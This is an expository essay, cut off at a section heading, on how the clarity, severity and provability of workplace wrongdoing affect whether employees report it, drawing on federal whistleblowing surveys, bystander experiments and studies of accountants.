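# How ambiguity, severity and strength of evidence predict whether employees report wrongdoing

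## What counts as a report, and the three properties that may predict one

Employees who see something wrong at work often say nothing. In the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993), which covers a survey from late 1992, half of the federal employees who had observed illegal or wasteful activity said that they had reported it. In 1983 the figure was 30%. (The Board is an independent agency that hears appeals from federal employees and studies the civil service.)

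An average like that is little help in judging whether a particular sign of trouble would reach someone with the power to act, because many things change the odds. In 1992, 59% of the observers who kept quiet thought that nobody would do anything about the problem, and 33% feared retaliation. Age mattered too. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) shows that in the 1983 survey, observers in their fifties reported 40% of the time and those in their twenties 18%. An outsider rarely knows who will see a problem or how much they trust their managers, but can usually estimate how clearly wrong the problem is, how serious it is, and how well an employee could prove it.

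### Who counts as an observer, and what counts as a report

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), Near and Miceli defined whistleblowing as current or former members of an organization disclosing "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or bodies with some power to act. *The Sound of Silence*, a literature review on a Canadian government website, calls this perhaps the most frequently used definition.

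A report must go to someone who can act on it, so complaining to a spouse is not whistleblowing. The Board applied the same rule in 1992 when it left friends, family members and coworkers out of its count. Including them raises the rate from 50% to 62%, so roughly 12% of observers told only people who could not be expected to fix anything.

The definition presupposes that the practice is wrong, so it fits less well in the many hard cases that begin with an employee who isn't sure. The following broader terms avoid this problem. An *observer* is an employee who has seen, or has direct evidence of, something that may be wrongdoing. An observer makes a *report* by telling someone who could act on it, and the *reporting rate* is the share of observers who do so.

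Reports can be internal, to a supervisor or an inspector general (an agency's own investigator), or external, to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. Internal reports are far more common. In 1992, 36% of observers told their immediate supervisor and 20% told someone higher up, while 2% went to Congress and fewer than 1% to the news media.

### Three federal surveys and a change of wording

The Board's surveys are the main source of overall reporting rates here, and their designs matter for how far to trust the numbers.

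| Survey year | Questionnaires | Replies | Share who were observers | Share of observers who reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 7,563 delivered | 4,897 | 23% | 30% |
| 1992 | 20,851 sent | 13,432 | 18% | 50% |
| 2010 | 71,970 sent | about 42,000 | 11% | no comparable figure |

The rise from 30% to 50% may partly reflect a change in the question rather than a change in behavior. The Board's explanations for the rise included the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 and new programs that encouraged federal employees to raise problems, and these may well have helped.

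In 1983 the Board asked observers, yes or no, whether they had reported the activity "to any individual or group", and warned them that an informal mention to a coworker did not count. In 1992 it gave them a list of possible recipients, with the immediate supervisor near the top, and told them to mark all that applied. An employee who had complained informally to a supervisor could easily have answered no to the 1983 question but marked the supervisor in 1992. A 1980 survey put the same yes-or-no question to employees of 15 agencies and also found that 30% of observers reported, so the figure changed only after the wording did. The new wording may therefore explain some of the rise, but we can't tell how much, because a decade and a new law also separated the surveys. A sensible starting estimate for federal employees is 30% to 50%.

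The 2010 survey shows no sign of a further rise in reporting. In the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), 35.0% of observers had told nobody, down from 39.8% in 1992, but 33.4% had told their immediate supervisor, compared with 35.9% in 1992, a difference well inside the survey's margin of error. External reports stayed rare: 1.8% of observers went to Congress or its staff, 1.5% to law enforcement, 1.1% to the Office of Special Counsel (the federal office that receives whistleblowers' disclosures) and 0.6% to the media. A forecast of whether an observer will report externally should therefore start from a few percent.

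### Ambiguity, severity and evidence strength

*Ambiguity* is doubt about whether what the observer saw is wrongdoing or danger, which can remain even when everyone knows the facts. *Severity* is how much harm the observer thinks the matter does or could do. *Evidence strength* is how well the observer could show others that the facts are as claimed.

People often confuse ambiguity, severity and strength of evidence, so an invented case may help to distinguish them. Ana, a technician at a chemical plant, sees her supervisor switch off the leak alarm on a chlorine tank one night until morning. The wrongdoing is unambiguous because the plant's rules forbid this. It is severe because an unnoticed leak could kill the night shift. The evidence is strong because Ana saw it happen and has a copy of the control-room log, which shows the supervisor's login and the time.

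Suppose instead that the rule lets supervisors switch off an alarm "during maintenance", and that the supervisor spent ten minutes cleaning a sensor that night. Some of the plant's technicians think that cleaning counts as maintenance and that the alarm may then stay off until the next shift. Others think this is absurd. The chlorine and the log are the same as before, but the case is now ambiguous. More proof of what happened wouldn't settle it, because nobody disputes what happened.

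In another version of the case, the rule is again a flat prohibition, but the tank holds salt water and the worst leak would ruin a floor. This lowers only the severity, because the supervisor has still broken a clear rule and Ana can still prove it.

The final version of the case involves chlorine again, but the system keeps no log. Ana was alone when she saw the supervisor at the panel, and the supervisor will deny it. She has no doubt that the act was wrong and dangerous, but she has no way to convince anyone else.

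In real workplaces the three properties tend to vary together or in opposite directions, which makes their separate effects hard to find. In the 1992 survey, the activity that observers most often named as the worst they had seen, at 35%, was waste caused by a badly managed program. The Board noted that two people could watch the same events in such a program and perceive them completely differently, which is hardly true of a bribe. Of those who named this kind of waste, 31% estimated its cost at more than $100,000, against 8% of those who named anything else. And 70% said that it had occurred elsewhere in the agency, against 56% for other activities. Outsiders often don't know why a decision was made. Because the ambiguous cases in this survey also tended to be costlier and were often the ones that observers were worst placed to judge, a simple comparison of reporting rates can't separate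 the effects of these features.

### How researchers study reporting

Three kinds of study address the question. *Surveys of observers*, like the Board's, ask people about things they saw, so the events and the risks were real. But the Board let respondents decide what was illegal or wasteful, so an employee who saw the same events but considered them neither would have answered that he had observed nothing and would not have been counted. That is a serious gap for research on ambiguity. *Vignette experiments* fill part of it. The researcher writes a short case, changes one feature from reader to reader, much as the versions of Ana's night differ, and asks how likely a report would be. Because readers are assigned versions at random, any difference in the answers beyond sampling error comes from that feature. But readers state only an intention, and people intend to report more often than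 they do. *Laboratory games* with real stakes measure what people do. One participant sees another cheat or cause a loss, and can report it only by giving something up, usually money. The sums are small, though, and nobody's career is at risk.

Most of this literature studies people's intentions to report wrongdoing. Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues (2021), in *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, reviewed 217 studies of what makes people intend to blow the whistle. Participants responded to invented scenarios in 117 of the studies, gave general views on reporting in 70, and described past events in only 30. This imbalance is partly because the reviewers were looking for studies of intentions. Most of the studies were also small, with a median of about 225 participants.

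### What an AI evaluation is

An *AI evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The developer or an outside group may run it before or after the model's release. An employee may see a worrying result before anyone outside the company does. Such a result is a possible sign of danger, but unlike a switched-off alarm, its meaning is often uncertain from the start.

Suppose testers give a model fifty attempts to break into a practice computer network, and it succeeds in four. Its estimated success rate is 8%, but with so few attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%. The result also depends on the instructions and software tools the testers supplied, so a second team might get a very different rate from the same model. The rate may not hold outside the test either, because the practice network may be easier to break into than a real one, and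 the model may behave differently in ordinary use. Two engineers could agree on all these points and still disagree about whether 8% is alarming.

An employee with this result may have a complete record of all fifty attempts, which would let her prove what the model did. The record would not settle whether that behavior is dangerous, so she would be in the same position as Ana, who had the log but faced a disputed maintenance rule.

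### The order of the estimate

An estimate for a particular case, whether it concerns a bribe or a test result, can go in this order:

1. Clarity. Would an employee who saw this recognize it as wrong or dangerous? If not, the question of reporting never comes up.
2. Severity, as the observer would judge it at the time.
3. Evidence strength: what the observer could actually put in front of someone else.
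4. Combination. The three may not simply add up. Strong proof may be worth little if nobody agrees on what it proves.
5. Correction for stated intentions, wherever the figures come from people who said what they would do.
6. The legal test. Whistleblower laws often protect a reporter who had a *reasonable belief*, meaning good grounds, even if the belief proves wrong. The estimate has to consider whether the observer's doubts would leave her outside that protection, or lead her to think so.

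Most people would probably guess that employees report clear, serious, documented wrongdoing and let doubtful cases pass, and early research supports them. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) analyzed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations and found that observers were more likely to report if they had convincing evidence and if the wrongdoing was serious. (The Board's 1980 survey drew 8,592 replies from 15 agencies, so these are very probably the same people.) The 1992 survey roughly supports the finding on severity, since observers reported some types of wrongdoing more than twice as often as others.

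Still, the claim needs testing. It doesn't specify how much more likely a report becomes, and it combines three properties, so it could look true even if only one of them mattered. Employees who have already reported something also have reason to remember the evidence as convincing. Clarity might even work against a report in some cases, because a problem that is obvious to one employee is probably obvious to the boss. One respondent to the 1992 survey had seen wasteful and improper activities but never reported them, explaining that the supervisors already knew and had chosen to ignore them.

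## Judging whether an observer will see wrongdoing at all

The respondent who kept quiet because the supervisors already knew had decided that the activities were wasteful and improper. Many employees who see similar activities never reach that conclusion. A technician who watches a supervisor switch off an alarm and assumes there is a good reason sees nothing to report, and better legal protection or a friendlier boss won't change that. The estimate therefore starts with how the observer interprets the event before turning to severity and proof.

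### Five steps from noticing to acting

The idea that interpretation comes first is borrowed from research on emergencies. In the late 1960s the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley studied why bystanders so often fail to help, and they proposed that a bystander has to get through five steps before doing anything. Horizon of Reason's *helping behaviour*, a web page on the subject, describes the model as a decision tree in which a person can drop out at any stage. Brazier (2007) applied it to workplaces in a blog post about people who violate a safety procedure, and turned the later steps into questions such as "Am I responsible?" and "What can I do?". For a technician at Ana's chemical plant, the steps would go like this:

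1. Notice the event. She has to see that the alarm is off.
2. Interpret it. She has to conclude that this is wrong or dangerous, and not ordinary maintenance.
3. Take responsibility. She has to think that it is up to her to do something, and not up to the other technicians on the shift.
4. Know what to do. She needs some idea of whom to tell.
5. Act. She has to decide that speaking up is worth the trouble it may cause her.

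Even if 80% of the people who reached each of the five steps got through it, only about 33% of those who started would act.

Research on whistleblowing mostly concerns the last three steps. Near and Miceli's 1985 model, for example, starts with employees who already believe that they have evidence of wrongdoing. Similarly, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's 1992 questionnaire gave observers who had stayed silent eleven specific reasons to choose from. Fear of retaliation belongs to the fifth step, and "I was not sure to whom I should report", which 14% chose, belongs to the fourth. The list had no option for observers who weren't sure that the activity was wrong. They might have ticked "not enough evidence" as the closest option, though lacking evidence is different from doubting that the activity was wrong.

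### Staged accidents with and without a cry

Russell Clark and Larry Word tested the second step with staged accidents in *Why Don't Bystanders Help? Because of Ambiguity?* (1972). Students waited alone, in pairs or in groups of five while a maintenance man in the next room pretended to fall. They helped every time when they heard him fall and then cry out in agony, but only about 30% of the time when they heard the fall without a cry.

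In Clark and Word's second paper, *Where Is the Apathetic Bystander?* (1974), a technician seemed to get a severe electric shock, and this time the experimenters varied how much of the accident the students could make out. Helping was again very common in the clearest version and fell as the accident became more ambiguous. Solomon, Solomon and Stone (1978), in *Helping as a Function of Number of Bystanders and Ambiguity of Emergency*, similarly found in one field study and three laboratory studies that ambiguity reduced helping. It also widened the gap in helping between people who were alone and people in groups.

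Ambiguity may not explain all of the drop from 100% to 30%. A cry of agony removes any doubt that there has been an accident, but it also suggests that the man is badly hurt. Some of the students who heard no cry may have been sure that he had fallen but thought he was fine. The cry probably raised severity as well as clarity, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

The students didn't know whether the man was injured, a question of fact they could have settled by opening a door. No such check would settle whether cleaning a sensor counts as maintenance. The students also risked little by checking, whereas an employee who asks why the alarm was off may annoy the person who switched it off. These differences suggest that ambiguity could matter even more at work than in the laboratory. But an employee often has weeks to react, rather than seconds, and an unclear sign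 may become clear in that time.

People who would almost certainly act in a clear case often do nothing in an unclear one. This general finding carries over to workplaces, though the 30% figure does not. The participants in both conditions were ordinary students, so we needn't assume that those who stayed in their chairs were unusually callous or timid.

Limited evidence from outside the laboratory fits this. PsyBlog's *Bystander Effect And The Diffusion Of Responsibility* describes a study by Philpot and colleagues of public fights caught on security cameras, in which bystanders intervened about 90% of the time, far more often than their reputation suggests. This may be partly because a fight is hard to mistake for anything else. But fights are also serious, so it is again hard to separate the effect of clarity from that of severity.

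### The people a survey leaves out

In 1992 the Board asked federal employees whether they had personally observed, or obtained direct evidence of, one or more "illegal or wasteful ...". It told them not to count things they had read in the newspaper or heard as a rumor. Eighteen percent said yes, and the Board calculated its reporting rate from only those employees.

Most of the other 82% had presumably seen nothing out of the ordinary. Some must have seen something odd and decided it was fine, and others must have been unsure whether it was wrong. The survey doesn't show how many people were in each group.

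Suppose 100 employees can all see that one contractor keeps winning work at rather high prices. Twenty of them call this wrongdoing, and ten of those twenty report it. A survey like the Board's would find twenty observers and ten reports, a reporting rate of 50%. But by the definition used here, all 100 employees are observers because what they saw may be wrongdoing, so the true rate is 10%.

Now suppose the sign is clear, such as a manager openly taking cash from the contractor, and 90 of the 100 employees call it wrongdoing. As before, half of those employees report it.

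| | Unclear sign | Clear sign |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who see it | 100 | 100 |
| Employees who call it wrongdoing | 20 | 90 |
| Employees who report it | 10 | 45 |
| Reporting rate a survey would find | 50% | 50% |
| Reporting rate among everyone who saw it | 10% | 45% |

Employees were four and a half times as likely to report the clear sign as an unclear one, but the survey showed no effect of clarity.

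The chance that a person who sees a sign of possible wrongdoing will report it equals the chance that they interpret it as wrongdoing, multiplied by the reporting rate among people who do. Surveys of people who say they observed wrongdoing measure only that reporting rate.

This can overcorrect a little, because people who are unsure sometimes speak up anyway. If eight of the eighty undecided employees ask a manager whether the contractor's prices are normal, their questions count as reports because they have told someone who could act. The true reporting rate is then 18%. A survey that counts only employees who concluded that there was wrongdoing would also miss those eight.

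The share of all employees who report wrongdoing can fall even when the reporting rate among observers stays the same. According to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's 1984 report, about 45% of employees in 1980 said that they had observed illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. In 1983, the figure was 25% in the agencies that both surveys covered. About 30% of observers reported the activity in both years, so the share of all employees who reported something fell by nearly half, from about 14% to about 8%.

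There may have been less waste to see in 1983, employees may have become less inclined to call what they saw waste, or differences between the two surveys may have contributed to the change. The Board deliberately didn't treat its figures as a measure of how much wrongdoing there was, so they can't be used to choose between these explanations.

### Waste caused by a badly managed program

If people let doubtful cases pass, as is commonly thought, observers should report vaguer kinds of wrongdoing less often than clearly defined ones. The 1992 survey allows a rough test of this, because the Board said that one of its categories, "waste caused by a badly managed program", required more subjective judgment than the rest.

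Theft and bribery are usually easier to recognize than bad management, because almost anything can count as bad management. Some respondents gave affirmative action as their example of waste, and the Board pointed out that people who ran or benefited from such programs would probably see them very differently. Observers can also disagree about bribery. One respondent complained that doctors at their institution regularly accepted meals from a drug company and considered this "a form of bribery", but the doctors might not have seen it that way.

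Nevertheless, 52% of the observers who named a badly managed program reported it, compared with 50% of observers overall. They made up 35% of observers, so the rate among the rest was about 49%. With groups of roughly 850 and 1,600 people, a three-point gap could easily be chance. Rates for the other nine types of wrongdoing ran from 35% to 78%, so badly managed programs, the most subjective category, fell near the middle.

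This seems to count against the common view, but severity may have offset ambiguity. These observers gave higher cost estimates (31% above $100,000, against 8% for other activities) and were more likely to say that the waste happened frequently (52% against 42%). The pattern wasn't limited to 1992, since badly managed programs were also the most commonly observed and most expensive problem in 1980 and 1983. If high costs make people more likely to report and doubt makes them less likely, the two effects could roughly cancel out and leave a reporting rate close to the average.

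The explanation is plausible, but it rests on doubtful cost estimates. The Board noted that someone who sees the government buy a defective vehicle can look up the price on the invoice. The cost of a badly run recruiting program includes travel, time spent designing interviews, and the loss of good candidates who went elsewhere, and there is no invoice for these. An employee angry enough to call a program waste may also overestimate its cost. The 31% might then partly reflect how strongly these observers felt rather than how much money the government lost.

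Selection offers another explanation, one that doesn't depend on the costs. Everyone in the category had already got past the second step. Many of their colleagues presumably watched the same programs, saw nothing worse than normal bureaucracy, and so are not in the 52%. Those who remain felt sure enough to call what they saw waste, and they may well be the most willing to complain about it. Ambiguity could therefore have prevented many reports without lowering the measured rate.

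The result therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that once employees have decided a program is wasteful, they report it about as often as other observers report other kinds of wrongdoing. We can't infer from it that employees who see a doubtful sign will report it 52% of the time.

Other surveys that compare types of wrongdoing have the same difficulty. Near, Rehg and colleagues (2004), in *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?*, analyzed a survey of employees at a large military base. Employees who had observed mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations were significantly more likely to report than those who had observed stealing, waste, safety problems or discrimination. The types that employees were more likely to report don't seem to be the clearer ones. Mismanagement, which is among the vaguest types of wrongdoing at work, was reported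 more than stealing, which is among the clearest. Waste is also vague, but it was in the less-reported group with stealing.

The type of wrongdoing was also related to its cost and to the quality of the evidence, so this comparison can't show how much clarity matters on its own. It also leaves out everyone who saw a questionable decision and didn't think of it as mismanagement. *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (2011), a later study of management accountants and financial fraud, again found that the type of wrongdoing affected the likelihood of a report, and that type was related to how serious the accountants thought the issue was. These studies show that employees treat different kinds of wrongdoing differently, but they can't show that ambiguity is the reason.

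A better test would be a vignette experiment that changes only how clearly the act breaks a rule, as the first two versions of Ana's night do. A researcher could ask technicians who read the vignettes whether the supervisor did anything wrong and, separately, whether they would report it. Answers to the first question would supply the number that the surveys leave out, though answers to the second would still be only intentions.

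### How employees behave when they are unsure

Employees who are unsure whether they have seen wrongdoing rarely decide to stay silent and more often ask a colleague. In the Board's 1992 survey, observers mentioned telling coworkers more often than telling anyone else, including the immediate supervisor. The Board didn't ask why. Some were no doubt just venting, and others may have wanted to know whether the activity looked as bad to someone else as it did to them.

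Korte's *Group Influences on the Helpfulness of Accident Witnesses* suggests that a witness in a crisis looks to other witnesses to confirm his own reading of it. If they don't react, he can't tell whether they share that reading, and he may not trust it enough to act. Something similar could easily happen in an office. An employee who asks a colleague "Is this normal?" and gets a shrug has learned very little about the activity, but she may well drop the matter. If the colleague says that it worried him too, she has more reason to trust her own reading.

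Others settle on an innocent explanation. A drawing in Macmillan's *When Will People Help Others?*, a textbook exercise, shows a man lying in the street with four people around him. One of them thinks he must be drunk, and another thinks he must be OK because nobody is paying attention. At work, an employee might similarly assume that the lawyers must have approved the contract, or that the program has always run this way. Brazier discusses a case in which several people violated a procedure, and thinks they likely did so because others were already doing it and nobody had raised concerns. In a case like that, colleagues' silence both discourages reports and makes the violation look like the normal way to do the job, so more people join in.

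The innocent explanation is sometimes correct, especially when the person with doubts is looking at another group's work from outside, as most of those who named a badly managed program were. So people who keep a doubt to themselves aren't always afraid to report it, and a workplace where everyone reported every doubt might not find much more wrongdoing.

Employees can also wait for more information, which is often reasonable at any given moment and therefore hard to stop doing. One respondent to the 1992 survey had reported waste and was told that the managers would correct it next time, but two such occasions had since passed. Someone less sure that the problem was real could have spent both occasions waiting to find out. The deadline matters in a forecast because an employee may be much less likely to report an unclear sign within a week than within a year. If the activity is dangerous,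 the later report may be useless.

Latané and Darley's steps are probably less separate than they look, because whether an employee recognizes wrongdoing may depend on how hard it would be to report. A technician who dreads a confrontation with her supervisor has a motive to believe that cleaning a sensor counts as maintenance. If she comes to believe it, her fear of the fifth step has stopped her at the second, and she will sincerely say afterwards that she saw nothing wrong.

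### Estimating the missing number

An observer is more likely to see an act as wrongdoing if a written rule forbids it and the people who do the work agree on what the rule means. She is also more likely to see it that way if she knows enough to rule out an innocent explanation, and less likely if her colleagues have seen the same thing and carried on as usual.

These impressions can be turned into a rough figure by describing the sign to some people with similar jobs, without suggesting that anything is wrong, and asking what they make of it. If five out of twenty call it wrongdoing, the estimated share of observers who would see it that way is 25%. Multiplying that share by the starting rate of 30% to 50% for federal employees gives an estimated reporting rate of roughly 8% to 13%. The multiplication is needed because the starting rate covers only people who had already decided that what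 they saw was illegal or wasteful, as all of the Board's observers had. For a violation that nearly everyone recognizes, the estimate stays close to 30% to 50%.

With only twenty people, a standard 95% confidence interval for five who see wrongdoing runs from about 11% to 47%. The share is probably also too high, because people who are asked to judge a case look for a problem, and a technician walking past a control panel at the end of a shift usually doesn't.

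## Judging how serious the matter looks

An employee can be sure that something is wrong and still decide that it isn't worth reporting. A clerk who sees a colleague take home a box of office pens knows that this is theft but probably won't report it, though she might if he took the payroll money. Nearly all studies find that severity makes reports more likely. The size of the effect is less clear, partly because people mean several different things by "serious".

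### Six things that can make a matter serious

In 1991 Thomas Jones, a business ethics scholar at the University of Washington, pointed out a gap in the existing models of how people make ethical decisions. *Putting the Pieces Back Together*, a later paper on his account, explains that none of them could distinguish an egregious act, such as releasing a dangerous product, from a trivial one, such as pilfering office supplies. Jones filled the gap with *moral intensity*, "the extent of issue-related moral imperative in a situation", or how strongly an issue presses on a person morally.

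Jones divided moral intensity into six components, which Taylor and Curtis (2007), in *Whistleblowing in Audit Firms*, applied to auditors who see a superior break the rules. Examples from a chemical plant like Ana's may make them easier to grasp:

- *Magnitude of consequences* is the total harm that the act does. A leak that kills ten workers has a greater magnitude than one that gives them sore throats.
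- *Social consensus* is how far people agree that the act is wrong. Nearly everybody condemns an inspector who takes cash to overlook a broken alarm. People disagree more about one who lets the plant buy him lunch.
- *Probability of effect* is the chance that the act will really cause the harm. An alarm that is off is more likely to end in disaster on a corroded tank than on a new one.
- *Temporal immediacy* is how soon the harm would come. A chlorine leak could kill someone tonight, while a solvent seeping into the soil might take twenty years to reach the town's wells.
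- *Proximity* is how close the observer feels to the victims. Ana eats with the night shift but has never met the people who live near the company's plant in another country.
- *Concentration of effect* is how narrowly a given amount of harm falls. Cheating one worker out of $10,000 in wages is more concentrated than overcharging 10,000 customers by a dollar each.

People can call a matter serious because harm is likely, because the harm would be large, or because the act is disgraceful. Suppose three technicians each rate a problem 6 out of 7 for seriousness. The first has seen a valve that is certain to spill waste and do $1 million of damage. The second has seen a valve with a 1% chance of failing and doing $100 million of damage, which is the same expected loss. The third has seen an inspector take a $50 bribe, which may do no damage but which everyone she knows would find disgraceful.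 A study that measures only overall seriousness would treat all three technicians alike.

Severity here means how large the harm is, how likely and how soon. Agreement that the act is wrong is separate and belongs with clarity, so a forecaster who allowed for it in the first step shouldn't count it again. The probability of harm can be mistaken for ambiguity. A technician who has no idea whether an old valve could fail is unsure whether there is any danger. If she knows that one in a hundred valves of this type fails each year, she knows there is some danger and has a fairly good idea of how severe the problem is.

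Some of the six components seem to matter more than others. In *Moral Intensity*, Kusyk and Schwartz (2025) classified 125 empirical papers by the effect each component had on ethical decisions. Only magnitude of consequences and social consensus had a consistent positive association with ethical decisions. Probability, immediacy and concentration had a moderate relationship, and proximity had a weak one.

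Those papers cover ethical decisions in general, and deciding whether to report someone else differs somewhat from deciding whether to cheat. *Ethical Decision-Making in the Domain of Whistle-Blowing* reports mixed support for Jones's account in a test on observers of other people's misconduct. The components that predicted whether observers thought an act was unethical differed from those that predicted whether they intended to report it.

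In an experiment for *How Does Moral Intensity Impact the Moral Judgments and Whistleblowing Intentions*, Sennetti, Shawver and Clements (2015) presented two cases to 220 professional accountants, most of them certified public accountants. They measured moral intensity as the overall harm the accountants perceived and the pressure they felt from society. Perceived harm seemed to affect how the accountants evaluated the ethics of the cases, while perceived pressure seemed to affect their intention to blow the whistle.

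If this is right, some of the apparent effect of harm on reporting may come from what the observer expects other people to think. The evidence for this is only suggestive, however. Sennetti and colleagues stated both findings cautiously. They thought that the role of moral intensity might vary with the context and that intentions to report probably depend on many other things.

### What federal employees did about different kinds of wrongdoing

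The 1992 survey of federal employees provides evidence from real cases. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked observers to name the most serious illegal or wasteful activity they had seen, then calculated how many had reported it. The figures in the last column below are approximate, calculated by multiplying roughly 2,400 observers by the share who named each type, as given in the Board's 2011 report.

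| Type of wrongdoing | Observers who reported it | Approximate number of observers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting bribes or kickbacks | 78% | 5 |
| Tolerating a danger to public health or safety | 78% | 115 |
| Other serious violation of law or regulation | 59% | 310 |
| Waste from ineligible people receiving funds, goods or services | 56% | 120 |
| Stealing federal funds | 53% | 45 |
| Unfair advantage to a contractor, consultant or vendor | 46% | 95 |
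| Waste from unnecessary or deficient goods or services | 41% | 430 |
| Stealing federal property | 37% | 150 |
| Using an official position for personal benefit | 35% | 285 |

Badly managed programs, the most common type, came out close to the average.

The figure for bribes is very unreliable because it rests on about five people. About 115 people saw dangers to the public, so that figure is much more reliable, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 86%. This is far above the intervals for stealing property (29% to 45%) and misusing an official position (29% to 41%). People who saw a danger to the public were about twice as likely to report it as people who saw a colleague steal equipment, and this gap is too large to put down to chance. Reporting was 16 points higher for stolen funds than for stolen property, as one would expect if thefts of money tend to be larger, but only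 about 45 people saw funds stolen, so this gap could be chance.

The Board suggested that the high reporting rate for public dangers might reflect their severity, but that observers may also have been less confident that anyone would or could stop thefts of property and abuses of office. Another possibility is that people who see dangers to public health are often inspectors or nurses, whose job includes reporting them. In the review by Nicholls and colleagues, all five studies of this factor found stronger intentions to report among people whose role included reporting.

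A comparison within one type of wrongdoing avoids some of these problems. Stealing a drill and stealing a truck are about equally clear cases of theft, but the truck costs much more. The Board found that people who observed theft were more likely to report it the more they thought it cost, and the same held for personal use of an official position. This is probably the survey's best evidence that severity itself matters, although the theft of a truck may also be easier to prove.

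Only 6% of the observers who kept quiet said they did so because the activity wasn't serious enough. This seems to conflict with the evidence that severity strongly influences reporting. The figure is low partly because the question was about the worst thing they had seen, and an employee who thought something trivial might never have called it illegal or wasteful.

Severity may also affect reporting through employees' expectations of how others will respond. Taylor and Curtis argue that a more serious violation is more likely to lead to action, and that its seriousness implies that other people will see the need for a report. An employee who stays silent about a small theft because "nobody would do anything," which was by far the most common reason for silence, may therefore be reacting to the theft's size without saying so.

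When the Board asked federal employees in 2010 about wrongdoing they might see in the future, 58% said that concern it might not be serious enough would affect, to some or a great extent, whether they reported it. This is much higher than the 6%, but the 6% were explaining a decision they had already made, while the 2010 question was about a hypothetical decision and went to everyone, including people who had seen no wrongdoing.

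### Danger to life compared with other reasons

The Board also asked all employees, whether or not they had observed wrongdoing, how important various considerations would be in encouraging them to report it. In 1992, 96% said that a possible danger to people's lives would be very important. The next most important considerations, at 69% each, were that something would be done about the activity and that the reporter would be protected from reprisal. A serious cost to the government would be very important to 67%, a serious ethical violation that cost little to about half, and a cash award to 10%.

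The share of federal employees who considered danger to life "very important" fell from 95.7% in 1992 to 91.2% in 2010. The Board's 2010 figure of 97% looks like a slight rise because it also includes those who answered "somewhat important". The fall doesn't necessarily mean that employees cared less, because the 1992 questionnaire offered three possible answers and the 2010 one offered five, and a few people will usually choose a new middle option.

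Survey respondents risk nothing by saying that lives matter, and few would want to say otherwise, so the ratings are more useful for comparing kinds of harm. Danger to life and serious cost to the government are both forms of severity, yet the first scored almost 30 points higher in 1992. Forecasters should therefore be careful about putting deaths and financial losses on a single scale of seriousness.

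The ratings are less useful for predicting how many people will report. About one in five observers of a danger to public health or safety in 1992 told nobody who could act on it, in a workforce where almost everyone rated danger to life as very important. (Some of those dangers presumably threatened people's health without threatening their lives, so the two figures don't match exactly.)

### Experiments on the size of a fraud

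Accountants call an error *material* if it is large enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts, so researchers can vary severity by making a fraud material or immaterial. In *The Effects of Contextual and Wrongdoing Attributes on Organizational Employees’ Whistleblowing Intentions*, Robinson, Robertson and Curtis (2012) ran an experiment on professionals who might come across fraud at work. Participants were less likely to report immaterial fraud in a company's financial statements than material fraud. Since the two frauds differ mainly in size, this is good evidence that a larger harm makes people more willing to report.

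The participants were also less likely to report financial statement fraud than theft. This is harder to explain by total harm, because false accounts can mislead every investor and lender who reads them, while a theft usually hurts only the employer. Theft may be easier to recognize, or people may care more about harm that falls on one identifiable victim, which is Jones's concentration of effect. The ranking doesn't transfer well to other workplaces, since stealing property was near the bottom of the list in the federal survey.

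Robinson and colleagues also varied who knew about the fraud. People were less willing to report it when the wrongdoer knew they had found out, and when only they and the wrongdoer knew. The second result is the opposite of what bystander research would predict, since the only employee who knows of a fraud can't leave it to someone else to report. So an employee who alone discovers a serious matter may be less likely to report it than its seriousness suggests.

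Severity may also change how much other influences matter. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why come forward with information on a fraud?* describes an experiment in which Paul Andon, Clinton Free and three colleagues tested whether a financial reward would encourage about 80 professional accountants to report a fraud. Accountants who considered the fraud highly serious were willing to report it almost regardless of the reward, while those who considered it less serious responded more to the money.

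This makes sense if a grave matter already gives people most of the motive they need. But the sample was small for testing how two influences interact, and the accountants judged the seriousness themselves. They also rated how harmful and how morally wrong the false accounting was, and both ratings closely tracked their ratings of seriousness. The experiment therefore can't show whether they were responding to the amount of harm or to how wrong the fraud seemed.

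Taylor and Curtis had a similar difficulty with the three cases they gave to audit seniors at an international accounting firm. In one, a supervisor tells an auditor to sign off on a procedure nobody has completed. In another, a supervisor with a job offer from the client carries out part of the client's audit himself. In the third, a supervisor drives a car from the inventory of the dealership the firm is auditing, and discourages the auditor from doing some of the usual checks.

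A study of auditors measured moral intensity by combining the seriousness of each violation with the auditor's sense of responsibility for reporting it, so the measure does not isolate the effect of severity. Still, it predicted how likely the auditors were to report, how far they would persist, and whether they would support a colleague who reported. The finding on persistence is useful for forecasting because managers can ignore a first report, and the auditors seemed more willing to try again when the violation was serious.

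### Fourteen studies out of fourteen

Nicholls and colleagues reviewed 217 studies, including 14 on severity. In all 14, intentions to report were stronger when the wrongdoing was more severe. If severity made no difference and each result were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 14 going in the expected direction would be about 1 in 16,000.

Publication bias may explain some of the agreement on severity, because the review included only peer-reviewed work in English and studies that find no effect are harder to publish. But the studies in the same review disagreed about gender. Of the 12 that examined it, five found that women were more willing to report and seven found that men were. Two studies also compared severity with other predictors of intentions to report. Among Australian public employees, the seriousness of the wrongdoing and how much someone had suffered from it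 predicted intentions better than attitudes toward whistleblowing did. In the other study, perceived seriousness was more strongly linked to intentions than whether people could report anonymously.

The direction of the effect is therefore about as well established as anything in this field, but its size is less certain because counting positive results does not distinguish large differences from tiny ones.

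The review also lists seven studies of "moral intensity". Six found a positive relationship with intentions, and one found a partial relationship. Each study should be checked before it is counted as evidence for Jones's account, because Nicholls and colleagues define the term as the strength of a person's morals, whereas Jones meant a property of the issue.

### Why the effect might be smaller than it looks

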